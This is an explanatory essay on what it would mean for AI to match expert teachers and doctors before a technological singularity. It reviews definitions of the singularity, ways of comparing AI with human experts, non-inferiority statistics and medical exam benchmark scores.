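# Will AI match human experts in teaching and medicine well before a singularity, and what would count as matching them?

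## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) reaches parity with human experts at a task when it does the task at least as well as they do. Under one optimistic forecast, AI will reach parity with expert teachers and doctors well before a singularity, a hypothesised point at which AI-driven technological change accelerates beyond human prediction or control. The timing makes the forecast useful to anyone who runs a school or a clinic. If capable AI teachers and doctors arrive long before everything else changes, schools and clinics will have a stretch of fairly normal years, with normal budgets and laws, to decide what to do with them. A separate plan for them is probably worth little if they arrive during a general upheaval.

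The forecast combines two questions, one of which is what counts as parity. "As good as a doctor" could refer to exam marks, judgements on realistic cases, patient outcomes, or doing the whole job unsupervised, and a system might match doctors on some of these but not others. People who write about AI often don't specify which they mean. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), for example, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil credits AI with having mastered many of the hardest intellectual challenges, including the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the board game Go, and radiology. The rules of Go determine who has won, but mastering radiology might mean reading scans as accurately as radiologists do, catching cancers they would miss, or running the department.

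The other question is whether parity will come before a singularity, and by how many years. Someone could be right that AI will match good teachers but wrong that it will do so long before a singularity. Judging the timing requires knowing what "singularity" refers to, and writers have used the word for several different events.

### What "singularity" has meant

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it he names two predecessors. In a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam later paraphrased, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of ever faster progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, though von Neumann apparently meant ordinary technical progress. The British statistician Irving John Good supplied the mechanism that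 most later writers rely on.

In the passage that Vinge quotes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought this would lead to an "intelligence explosion", a self-reinforcing loop in which AI systems improve AI systems. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. He also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, which did not happen. His argument assumes that each improvement brings the next one within reach, but the loop would die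 out if better designs became harder to find faster than the designers became smarter.

Good defines his machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, which includes diagnosing illness and explaining fractions. AI must therefore match doctors and teachers in the intellectual parts of their jobs by the time such a machine exists. But the self-improvement loop requires only skill at designing machines. An AI could conceivably excel at that and still be very bad at helping a frightened seven-year-old, so the intelligence explosion could start before AI matches teachers and doctors. Good's argument also gives no basis for estimating how many years would separate the two.

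Vinge took over the loop and added the idea of a horizon. Once intelligence greater than human drives progress, he argued, the old models of how the world works stop being any use for prediction. He listed several routes there, including networks that "wake up", people joined closely to computers, and improvements to human biology, as well as AI in the usual sense. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. (He gave exact years because a critic, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing within thirty years for thirty years.)

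He expected automation to replace higher and higher-level jobs as a symptom of the approaching singularity. That supports the claim that AI will match experts before the singularity. But he also thought that if people could build a machine equal to a human, they could build a superior one shortly afterwards. That counts against "well before", at least if matching experts requires a machine with roughly the full range of human ability. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studied the risks of advanced AI, similarly define an intelligence explosion as human-level AI leading "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole.

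Kurzweil's singularity is a merger of people with machines. He expects nanotechnology to connect human brains to computing in the cloud, giving people millions of times their biological computing power. He dates this to around 2045, as he did in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He treats human-level AI as a separate, earlier event. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass a Turing test, meaning that it could communicate by text so well that nobody could tell it from a person. He repeated that date in 2005 and 2024. In an interview for Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he also gave 2029 as the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a computer that can do basically anything a human can do. He thought AGI would probably come sooner than that, and he kept 2045 for the singularity.

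The 2029 date comes from extrapolating the roughly exponential growth in computing power per dollar since 1939. Kurzweil told Science Friday that he had estimated the power needed to match a human at about a trillion calculations per second, then found the year in which the trend would reach it. This method can estimate when the hardware will be available, but not when someone will work out how to make it teach.

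The forecast about teachers and doctors follows almost directly from Kurzweil's two dates. If a computer can do anything a human can do in 2029, it can teach and diagnose then, sixteen years before the singularity he expects in 2045. But the sixteen-year gap depends on his unusual definition of the singularity. Kurzweil says that by the time an AI can pass the Turing test, it will be far beyond the best humans in most fields, and he expects self-improving AI during the 2030s. If the singularity starts with self-improving AI, as it does for Good, the gap on Kurzweil's calendar is only one to ten years. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, raised much the same objection to his method of dating. It found it unclear why the events he predicts for the early 2030s would not count as a profound and disruptive transformation when those of the mid-2040s do.

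### Claims that it has already begun

In 2026 several technology leaders began to describe the singularity as already happening. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects their statements. The founders of the payments company Stripe told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said similar things, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke more cautiously of "the foothills". Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, made the fullest case in an October lecture to the International Monetary Fund. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) describes the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and argues that the year had brought convincing evidence that this was beginning. Its examples include AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, drug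 candidates designed largely by AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment.

Clark quotes Vinge in support, but Clark's test is easier to pass. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought rapid progress without it would bring only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. *AI singularity explained*, a July 2026 article by Shivam, reports similar complaints from several academics. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said that rapid progress is not itself the singularity. Stuart Russell of Berkeley doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been met. The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of AI that improves itself, though he added that people inside such a transition may be unable to tell when they entered it.

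Whether the forecast is right can depend on which meaning of "singularity" is used. If the singularity began in January 2026, AI would have had to match teachers and doctors by about 2020 to have done so well before it, and the forecast is wrong unless someone can show that it did. If the singularity is Kurzweil's merger in 2045, AI could match them in the late 2030s and the forecast would still be right. The meaning that best fits the worry behind the forecast is between these two. It is the point at which AI-driven change becomes too fast for people to predict or control, most likely through an intelligence explosion. The evidence Clark lists shows only that science is speeding up with AI's help. Whether AI is already speeding up AI research in the way an intelligence explosion requires is a separate dispute.

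### "Well before" as a gap between two dates

The forecast is a claim about the gap S − P, where P is the year of parity and S is the year of the singularity. Nobody knows either date. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose someone expects parity around 2032 and a singularity around 2042, with bell-shaped uncertainty about both. The standard deviation (the usual spread around the average) is five years for parity and ten for the singularity, and "well before" means a gap of more than five years.

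The average gap is ten years. If the two dates are independent, the standard deviation of the gap is the square root of 5² + 10², or about 11 years, and the chance that the gap exceeds five years is about 67%. So even someone whose best guesses for the two dates are a decade apart should give the forecast roughly a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

The two dates are probably not independent. Cheaper computing or a better training method would bring both forward, and a long halt in AI development would push both back. With a correlation of 0.8, the spread of the gap is √(5² + 10² − 2 × 0.8 × 5 × 10), or about 6.7 years, and the chance rises to about 77%. So we can be fairly unsure when either event will happen but somewhat surer which will come first. Subtracting one survey's middle date from another's is also of little use unless we know how the two dates are correlated.

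The singularity may never happen. Vinge took this possibility seriously and imagined hardware progress levelling off, with very powerful machines in use but no runaway progress. AI might still come to match doctors and teachers in that world, though "before the singularity" would be only trivially true. The more interesting part of the forecast would still hold, because there would be plenty of normal years in which to use such systems.

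### Why teachers and doctors

Teaching and medicine are good tests for AI partly because they are hard in several ways at once. Both require a large body of knowledge, and existing exams make that part easy to measure. Both also require judgement about a particular person, often with many of the facts missing. Much of the work depends on relationships, since patients tell a doctor they trust how much they drink, and pupils put in effort for a teacher they would hate to disappoint. Some of the work also requires being physically present.

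Teaching and medicine also usually require a licence or certificate, although many private schools hire teachers without one. An AI system might therefore be good enough to prescribe years before it is legally allowed to, or a government might allow it to practise before there is good evidence that it is competent. Many countries are short of doctors and teachers, and the shortages tend to be worst in poor and rural areas. For people there, the realistic alternative to an AI may be a long wait or nobody at all, which is a much lower bar than a human expert.

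Mistakes show sooner in medicine than in teaching. A wrong dose can kill a patient within hours, while a year of bad mathematics teaching may go unnoticed until the next teacher finds gaps in what the students know.

Neither job is a single skill. A family doctor's main tasks are roughly these:

- taking a history, which includes drawing out what the patient has not volunteered
- examining the body: listening to a chest, pressing an abdomen, looking at a rash
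- choosing tests and interpreting the results
- making a diagnosis and deciding how urgent the problem is
- choosing treatment and prescribing safely alongside the patient's other drugs
- explaining, breaking bad news and agreeing on a plan that the patient will actually follow
- small procedures such as injections and stitches
- following long-term illness, often over many years
- prevention, from vaccination to advice on smoking
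- referring patients to specialists and coordinating their care
- keeping records and writing letters
- noticing abuse or neglect, and answering legally for all of the above

A school teacher's list has less overlap with this than one might expect, mainly because the teacher has perhaps thirty people in the room at once:

- planning lessons and the order in which topics come
- explaining new material
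- asking questions and checking who has understood
- giving individual help and feedback during practice
- marking work and grading it
- keeping order and attention in a class
- motivating pupils who would rather be elsewhere
- adapting the work for pupils with disabilities or a different first language
- pastoral care, including noticing when something is wrong at home
- supervising children physically, in the playground or the chemistry lab
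- dealing with parents and colleagues
- writing reports

A chat program can attempt a doctor's history-taking, diagnosis and explaining, but it cannot press on a patient's abdomen. A trial of an AI tutor that works with one pupil at a time tests explaining, questioning and feedback, but not keeping order in a class. Good results on a few of these tasks are valuable, but they don't show that AI can do the whole job of a doctor or teacher.

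### Four terms for reading the evidence

Most of the AI systems in question are large language models (LLMs), the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train an LLM on enormous amounts of text, and often on images and sound, until it can answer questions in ordinary language.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. For example, it might be a thousand multiple-choice questions from medical exams, scored by the percentage answered correctly. A benchmark is inexpensive to run and easy to repeat, but it tests only the tasks its makers included.

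A randomised controlled trial assigns people to conditions by chance, for instance half of a group of pupils to an AI tutor and half to their usual homework. If pupils chose for themselves, the keener ones might choose the tutor, and the effects of their keenness would look like effects of the tutor.

An effect size is one group's average score minus the comparison group's, divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out the scores are. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD would take a pupil from scoring higher than 50% of the comparison group to scoring higher than about 58%. Education researchers routinely use effect sizes because different tests have different scales. Medical trials more often report the outcome directly, such as how many patients in each group had a stroke.

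## What would count as parity

A claim that AI has reached parity with experts is testable only if it specifies the experts, the measure, and how much worse the AI can do on that measure and still count as a match. Changing any of these can change whether the same system passes. Forecasters who predict when AI will reach human level make these choices for themselves, so two forecasts can be about different events.

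The measure matters most, and it sorts parity into four kinds:

- Test parity is parity on exam questions or a benchmark.
- Case parity is parity on realistic cases or samples of work, such as a patient's notes or a pupil's essay, as judged by experts or against a known answer. Researchers tested for it when they compared an AI with doctors on cases from a Boston emergency department.
- Outcome parity is parity in what happens to the people served, such as how much pupils learn or how patients fare.
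- Role parity is parity across the whole job, with no human expert supervising.

### Why one kind does not imply the next

Exam questions usually supply the relevant facts and leave out the rest, while real cases contain distractions and gaps. LLMs already scored too near the top of older tests of medical knowledge for those tests to tell them apart. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) instead tested them on questions that general doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford about their own patients. The LLMs' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Every model also did worse when physicians changed details that should have made no difference to the advice. In teaching, a model might solve every problem on an exam and still not see why a pupil thinks that 1/3 + 1/4 = 2/7.

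Case parity doesn't guarantee outcome parity, because the patient or pupil has to use the answer. An excellent treatment plan doesn't help a patient who doesn't trust it or can't afford the drugs. Expert judges might prefer an AI's explanation of fractions to a teacher's, yet pupils who can get such explanations on demand might learn less because they stop working through the problems themselves. An AI can also reach outcome parity without case parity. A tutor that explains things slightly worse than a teacher, but is available every evening, might produce just as much learning.

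Outcome parity usually covers only one part of a job, and the people doing the other parts may contribute to the good results. For example, a teacher may decide which pupils need the AI tutor, and a doctor in a medical trial may step in if the AI gives dangerous advice.

Role parity is about what an AI can do, whether or not the law allows it. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, similarly defines general AI by what a system can do, because deployment also depends on legal and social hurdles. It puts autonomy on a separate scale, from a human doing everything, through AI as a tool or consultant, to a fully autonomous agent. People could build a very capable system and sensibly keep it at a lower level of autonomy. But it is hard to see how anyone could demonstrate role parity without letting an AI do the job with little or no supervision,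 so the evidence may come long after the ability.

### Which experts

*Levels of AGI* grades AI systems by comparing their performance with that of skilled adults. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. "Skilled" means having the skill in question, so the framework compares an AI's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. An AI as good as the median paediatrician would rate only as Competent, though most people would say it matched an expert.

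Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors' scores on a set of cases follow a bell curve with an average of 75% and a standard deviation of 8 points. An AI that scores 80% beats about 73% of the doctors but falls short of the 90th percentile (about 85%) and the 99th (about 94%).

Percentiles also don't specify who belongs in the sample. For diagnosing a rash, the skilled adults could be all doctors or only dermatologists. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival ways of settling claims about general AI, finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticize the framework for treating systems as either narrow or general. A doctor's job falls between the two, and an AI could reach the Virtuoso level at one of the job's tasks and be useless at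 another.

Whether AI appears to match doctors can depend on which doctors it is compared with. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* describes a review of 83 studies of diagnosis by models such as GPT-4, which are now long out of date. The models averaged 52.1% accuracy. Resident doctors, who are still in training, were 0.6% ahead of them, and expert physicians were 15.8% ahead.

Some proposals compare AI with a much broader group. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to its earlier framework, proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That makes sense for measuring general mental abilities such as memory and attention, which is the paper's aim. It would be a poor standard for medicine, since an AI could read heart traces better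 than 99% of such adults but worse than every cardiologist. Burnell and colleagues also warn that tests of general abilities are no substitute for evaluating a system on the work it will do.

Even experts make a weak baseline outside their specialty. A study that compares AI with "doctors" by asking cardiologists about skin conditions will make the AI look better than a comparison with dermatologists would. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether AI can predict the results of experiments, matched each human expert to questions from their own subfield.

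Researchers can also set a standard above any individual's performance. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI designs machine-learning experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as the expert baseline. If two experts each have an independent 50% chance of succeeding, the better of their attempts succeeds 75% of the time, so an AI could match either of them and still fall well short of the baseline. Committees have a similar advantage. If five doctors are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. Real committees gain less because doctors who learned from the same textbooks tend to make the same mistakes.

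*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* compared physicians and LLMs on 90 questions. Physicians were right on 73.3% of the questions that one physician answered alone and 91.7% of those that two answered, with a ruling to settle any disagreement. The two sets contained different questions, so luck may explain some of the gap. The LLMs were scored as a group, which counted as right on a question if at least half of them answered it correctly. The study therefore compared a committee of AI systems with physicians working alone or in pairs.

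Wu and colleagues also compared LLMs with doing nothing, the much lower bar that applies where there is no doctor. Doing nothing would have carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of their cases, a higher rate than that of any LLM they evaluated. That supports using an AI in such places, but it isn't evidence of parity with doctors.

### What the experts may use

A fair comparison gives both sides the same information and a comparable chance to use it. Burnell and colleagues want humans to have the same instructions, answer format and access to tools as the AI. *TasteVal* comes fairly close to this standard. Its organisers paid the experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field, then gave them the same time, computing budget and AI coding assistant as the systems under test. The experts could not use AI to design their experiments or interpret the results.

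Most comparisons are looser. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, the models read the cases in English, while 30 gastroenterologists read them in Chinese, in questionnaires of up to ten cases that they had two weeks to complete. Giving the doctors a Chinese version was reasonable, but a translation can lose a clue. A questionnaire completed after a long shift also measures something different from what a doctor would do for a patient in front of her, with a colleague next door.

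It is harder to settle whether the experts in the comparison should have AI help. Morris and colleagues leave this open, but suggest that the answer depends on what people would use instead of the AI being tested. They point out that we learn little about the safety of a self-driving car by comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety aids. By that reasoning, doctors without AI help are becoming an odd comparison, at least in the United States, where 66% of physicians use LLMs, according to a figure Wu and colleagues cite.

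To test how much AI helps physicians, they also had 101 generalist physicians each write plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 (an OpenAI model), and two with any resources they liked. Access to AI raised the physicians' scores, but those who used it still scored below the leading models working alone. They often left out good recommendations the AI had given them. If they had adopted every recommendation it made, the resulting plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the AI's.

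An LLM graded the plans and was strict about anything they implied but didn't state, which could penalise physicians who don't write down the obvious. But the study does show that "a doctor with AI" is at least two comparators: the doctor who uses the AI as doctors currently do, and the one who uses it well. For deciding whether to remove the human from the process, the right comparator is the doctor with AI, since that is what the patient would lose. The unaided doctor is more useful for tracking progress, because old and new results are hard to compare when the comparator improves with every new model.

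Readers can judge these choices only if researchers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests involving chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people formed the human baseline, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers who have no human baseline must explain why and justify whatever they used instead. Tests in teaching and medicine could follow the same requirements.

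### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

The usual significance test starts by assuming that the two sides are equally good. If the observed gap would be very unlikely under that assumption, researchers reject the assumption and call the difference significant. A non-significant result means only that they could not reject it. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) explains that this can happen because the two sides are alike or because the study was too small to tell. A researcher who wants to find "no significant difference" can therefore do so by testing very few cases.

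Suppose an AI answers 100 cases and a group of doctors answers 100 different ones, and both get 80% right. (These numbers are invented.) The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would bounce around from one study to the next, is

√(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/100) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 11 points, on either side of the measured difference. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference. So identical scores are compatible with an AI that is up to about 11 points better or worse than the doctors.

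Researchers can deal with this by using a non-inferiority test. Before the study, they set a margin, which is the largest shortfall they will still accept as "not worse". The AI passes only if the unfavourable end of the confidence interval falls inside the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the AI in the example doesn't pass, even though it scored the same as the doctors, so the study is inconclusive.

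Medical researchers routinely use this test. The CAP-IT trial compared lower with higher doses, and shorter with longer courses, of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) reports a margin of 8 percentage points and a difference of 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9. The less intensive treatment passed because the interval's upper limit, 3.9, is well below the 8-point margin.

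How many cases would the AI and the doctors need? The approximate formula for each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.05² ≈ 1,000.

The 1.96 means that an AI that is really 5 points worse has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The 0.84 gives an AI that is really equal an 80% chance of passing, which is called 80% power. Axelsson notes that many methodologists recommend 90% power for these trials, which requires about 1,350 cases per side. Because the formula divides by the square of the margin, a 10-point margin needs only about 250 cases per side, and a 2.5-point margin needs about 4,000.

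The calculation changes if both sides answer the same cases. Cases that both get right or both get wrong don't help to separate them, so the share of cases that exactly one side gets right replaces the 0.32 in the formula. If the two sides make mistakes independently, that share is still 0.32, and the study needs about 1,000 cases in total instead of 1,000 for each side. If both sides tend to fail on the same hard cases, the share might be only 0.16, and about 500 cases would be enough. If the AI fails mostly on cases doctors find easy, the share rises to as much as 0.40, and the study then needs about 1,250 cases.

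Repeating the same questions doesn't add cases. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of software agents, made 90 paired runs on only 15 tasks. The measured difference was zero, but when the analysis treated each task, rather than each run, as the unit, the interval ran from −0.089 to 0.100 against a margin of 0.10. The paper concludes that 15 tasks cannot establish non-inferiority. A comparison also needs enough experts, because a thousand cases answered by two doctors reveal much more about those two than about the profession.

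Published comparisons often treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence of parity, which is the mistake these tests are designed to prevent. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists' Support* found no significant difference between any of nine models and any grade of doctor on questions about breast cancer. The models' average scores ranged from 2.35 to 3, and senior doctors averaged 2.81. The study found no significant difference between the grades of doctor either, so it may have been too small to detect differences that matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors with a standard kind of AI advice did 5 points better than doctors without it. The paper calls the two groups "comparable", but the interval ran from −1.8 to 11.8, and an improvement of nearly 12 points would matter a lot in radiology.

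Small studies can also miss an AI's lead. On the 90 questions in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the LLMs scored 94.4% and the physicians 85.6%, but the difference was not significant (P = .08). In a very large study, even a small difference can be significant. With 20,000 cases per side, an AI that scored 79% to the doctors' 80% would be significantly worse but still comfortably non-inferior on a 5-point margin.

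### Choosing the margin

With a wide enough margin, almost any treatment counts as non-inferior. Axelsson suggests that the margin should be smaller than the smallest difference patients or clinicians would care about. It should also be no more than half of the established treatment's proven advantage over a placebo, using the low end of the estimate, so that a new treatment can't pass if it is barely better than a placebo. And if researchers are excited by a new treatment that is 0.15 SD better than an old one, they can't treat a loss of 0.15 SD as trivial.

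The same checks apply to teaching. Suppose earlier trials show that human tutoring raises scores by at least 0.3 SD over no tutoring (another invented figure). The margin for an AI tutor should then be at most half that, 0.15 SD. With that margin and 80% power, a trial needs about 700 pupils per group if researchers assign pupils individually. If they assign whole classes of 25, and a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes, they need about 2,400 per group, though adjusting for earlier test scores would reduce that number.

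Poorly run trials also make parity easier to show. If half the pupils in each group skip their sessions, the group with a human tutor and the group with an AI will end up looking alike. Axelsson warns that poor delivery hides real differences, which helps an investigator who hopes to show non-inferiority. He also warns that each new treatment can be slightly worse than the last and still pass. If one AI matched junior doctors and a newer AI matches the first, the newer one may still not match junior doctors.

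Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, did fix a margin in advance. They asked GPT-5.5 and two intensive-care specialists to predict which patients with a bleed around the brain would later suffer a dangerous loss of blood supply. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen patient who had the complication as higher risk than one who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Over three stages of data, the AI scored 0.703 to 0.747 and the specialists scored 0.712 to 0.764. The AI was non-inferior at every stage, using the margin of 0.10.

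That is better evidence than a non-significant difference, but 0.10 is a wide margin. The specialists scored only 0.21 to 0.26 above guessing, so an AI could fall short by nearly half of that advantage and still be within the margin. When the researchers scored the AI and the specialists at the same level of detail, the AI no longer passed on the first day's data. They say the result supports using the AI under a clinician's supervision, and it would be a stretch to conclude more from it.

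### When the answer key is wrong

Every score depends on a reference standard, the answer that the study treats as correct. In many real cases, that answer is an expert's opinion, and experts make mistakes.

An expert who is right 90% of the time might write the answer key for yes/no questions such as "Does this scan show a fracture?" or "Is this pupil's proof valid?" An AI that is always right would score 90%, because it would agree with the key only when the key is right. A second expert who is also right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, would score 82%, because she would agree with the key when both experts are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) and when both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). An AI that had learned to copy the first expert, mistakes included, would score 100%.

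A faulty key also shrinks differences. The perfect AI is 10 points better than the second expert, but its score is only 8 points higher. In general, a key that is right 90% of the time multiplies true gaps by 0.8 if everyone's mistakes are independent. An AI that is really 6 points worse than doctors would appear 4.8 points worse and, in a large enough study, could fall within a 5-point margin.

A panel is more reliable than a single expert. If three independent experts are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right about 97% of the time. Wu and colleagues had three physicians rate each possible action in their cases, and scored an error as severe only if all three agreed that it was. They also checked the LLM that did the grading against physicians, using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.80 between the grader and physicians,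 and 0.78 among physicians. The grader therefore agreed with physicians about as much as they agreed with each other, but they could still all share the same mistakes.

Panels tend to drop cases they can't settle. Ay and colleagues left 15 of 216 patients out of their main analysis because the panel couldn't classify them, and those may well be the patients who most need a good specialist.

It also helps if the judges don't know whose work they are judging. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists practised with the rating scales for 90 minutes, then independently rated the same 360 AI answers without knowing which model had written each one. Many studies report much less about their judges. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined papers from 2023 to 2025 in which people judged long AI-written texts, and found that researchers often left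 out important details and that their methods varied widely.

Where possible, it is better to check judgements against what happens later. Ay and colleagues could compare predictions with later scans and records, and a school can test a tutor's claim that a pupil has understood fractions by giving the pupil new problems a month later. But many of the most important judgements, such as whether a treatment plan was wise, can never be checked this clearly.

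### Errors of unequal size

An accuracy score counts all errors equally, but patients don't experience them that way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI makes minor errors in 6% of cases and dangerous errors in 2%, while a doctor makes minor errors in 11.5% and dangerous errors in 0.5%. The AI is right 92% of the time and the doctor 88%, so the AI wins on accuracy. Now count a minor error as 1 and a dangerous one as 50:

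- AI: 0.06 × 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.06 per case
- Doctor: 0.115 × 1 + 0.005 × 50 = 0.365 per case

By this count the AI does nearly three times as much harm as the doctor. The weight of 50 is arbitrary, but the doctor does less harm whenever a dangerous error counts for more than about 3.7 minor ones. Wu and colleagues weighted mild, moderate and severe errors 1, 8 and 24. With a weight of 24 for dangerous errors, the AI would still do more than twice as much harm. Wu's team chose their weights mainly because the ranking of systems changed little under nearby weights, not by measuring how badly injuries affect people, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores.

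Small studies can easily miss dangerous errors. An AI that makes such an error in 2% of cases has about a 13% chance of making none in 100 cases. Distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 0.5% rate with 80% power takes roughly 860 cases in each group.

Whether AI appears to match physicians can depend on which errors a study counts. More than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions, such as not recommending a test the patient needed. These are easy to miss because an incomplete answer can look complete. But a system can avoid omissions by recommending everything. An AI that sent every patient with a headache to hospital would rarely miss a brain tumour, but it would also send many people who didn't need to go. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares how physicians and LLMs judge the urgency of patients' needs, therefore counts harm separately from "overburden",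 meaning unnecessary escalation. Most of the LLMs were about as accurate as physicians on the basic cases, but most also escalated too often.

Teaching has the same problem, though there seems to be no agreed list of severe errors for it. Missing a child's hint that someone at home is hurting her is much worse than giving a clumsy explanation, but it wouldn't show up in a mathematics test. Averages over pupils can also mislead. If an AI tutor raised the stronger half of a class by 0.3 SD and set the weaker half back by 0.2 SD, the average would rise slightly.

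### A checklist for parity claims

Reporting guidelines cover part of what a reader needs. *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials* lists what the standard guideline requires of such trials, including the margin, the reason for choosing it, the sample-size calculation and the type of confidence interval. Studies of AI need some further questions:

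- Did the study test exams, cases, outcomes or the whole job, and does the claim go beyond that?
- Who were the humans, how many were there, and were they working in their own specialty? Was the bar their average, their best attempt or their joint verdict?
- Did both sides have the same information and enough time, and could the humans use AI?
- Did the researchers fix a margin before they saw the results? Would a hospital or school accept a loss of that size if it came from cutting staff?
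- How bad is the unfavourable end of the confidence interval?
- How many separate cases were there, leaving out repeated runs?
- Who decided the right answers, how often are such people wrong, and did they know which answers came from an AI?
- How many errors were dangerous, and was the study big enough to catch a dangerous error that happens once in 200 cases?
- Which patients or pupils did the researchers leave out?
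- Was the tested system the one that people actually use? When Wu and colleagues typed cases into clinical AI products by hand, the products scored lower than when software sent the cases directly, though the tests took place on different dates.

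## Exams and benchmarks

Matching experts on tests is the easiest kind of parity to check. In medicine, LLMs went from failing US licensing questions to beating the usual expert baseline in about four years. How well these scores measure LLMs' ability as doctors depends on what the examiners meant to test, and they wrote the exams for people.

### What a pass certifies

Examiners often set pass marks by the Angoff method. A panel of practitioners imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass, and estimates the probability that this candidate would get each question right. The average of the estimates becomes the pass mark. If the estimates for a four-question test were 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, the pass mark would be 60%. The pass mark is therefore the score expected of the weakest newcomer the profession is willing to admit, who is far below an expert.

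The exam is also only one of several checks on a human. By the time American doctors get a full licence, they have examined real patients in medical school and worked under supervision in a hospital for at least a year. Examiners can therefore leave some skills for supervisors to check, such as noticing that a patient is too breathless to finish a sentence. In 2021 the organisers of the US exam dropped the part in which candidates examined actors playing patients. Many US states similarly test teachers on their subject and on teaching methods, and also require supervised classroom practice.

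We can infer more from a person's exam score than from an LLM's, because people who know enough to pass have nearly always picked up many other skills along the way. An LLM can have the knowledge without those skills.

### Scores on medical exams

The standard benchmark for US licensing questions is MedQA. Most of its 1,273 test questions describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step in treatment, with four options. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen models on it in September 2026 and set their scores beside older ones:

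| System | Year | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|
| Best specially trained model | 2022 | 50.3% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 2022 | 60.2% |
| *Human pass mark* | | *60%* |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 2023 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 86.1% |
| Med-PaLM 2 (Google) | 2023 | 86.5% |
| *Human expert* | | *87%* |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) and Qwen 3.7 Plus (Alibaba) | 2026 | 94.7% |

The scores from 2022 and 2023 are out of date. Qwen 3.5 9B, a model small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, now scores 91.9%. The top scores have nearly stopped rising, though, because there is little left to gain. GPT-5 had already reached 94.1% in 2025, according to a figure cited in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026). A score of 94.7% leaves 68 wrong answers, and some of those questions probably have a disputed or mistaken answer key.

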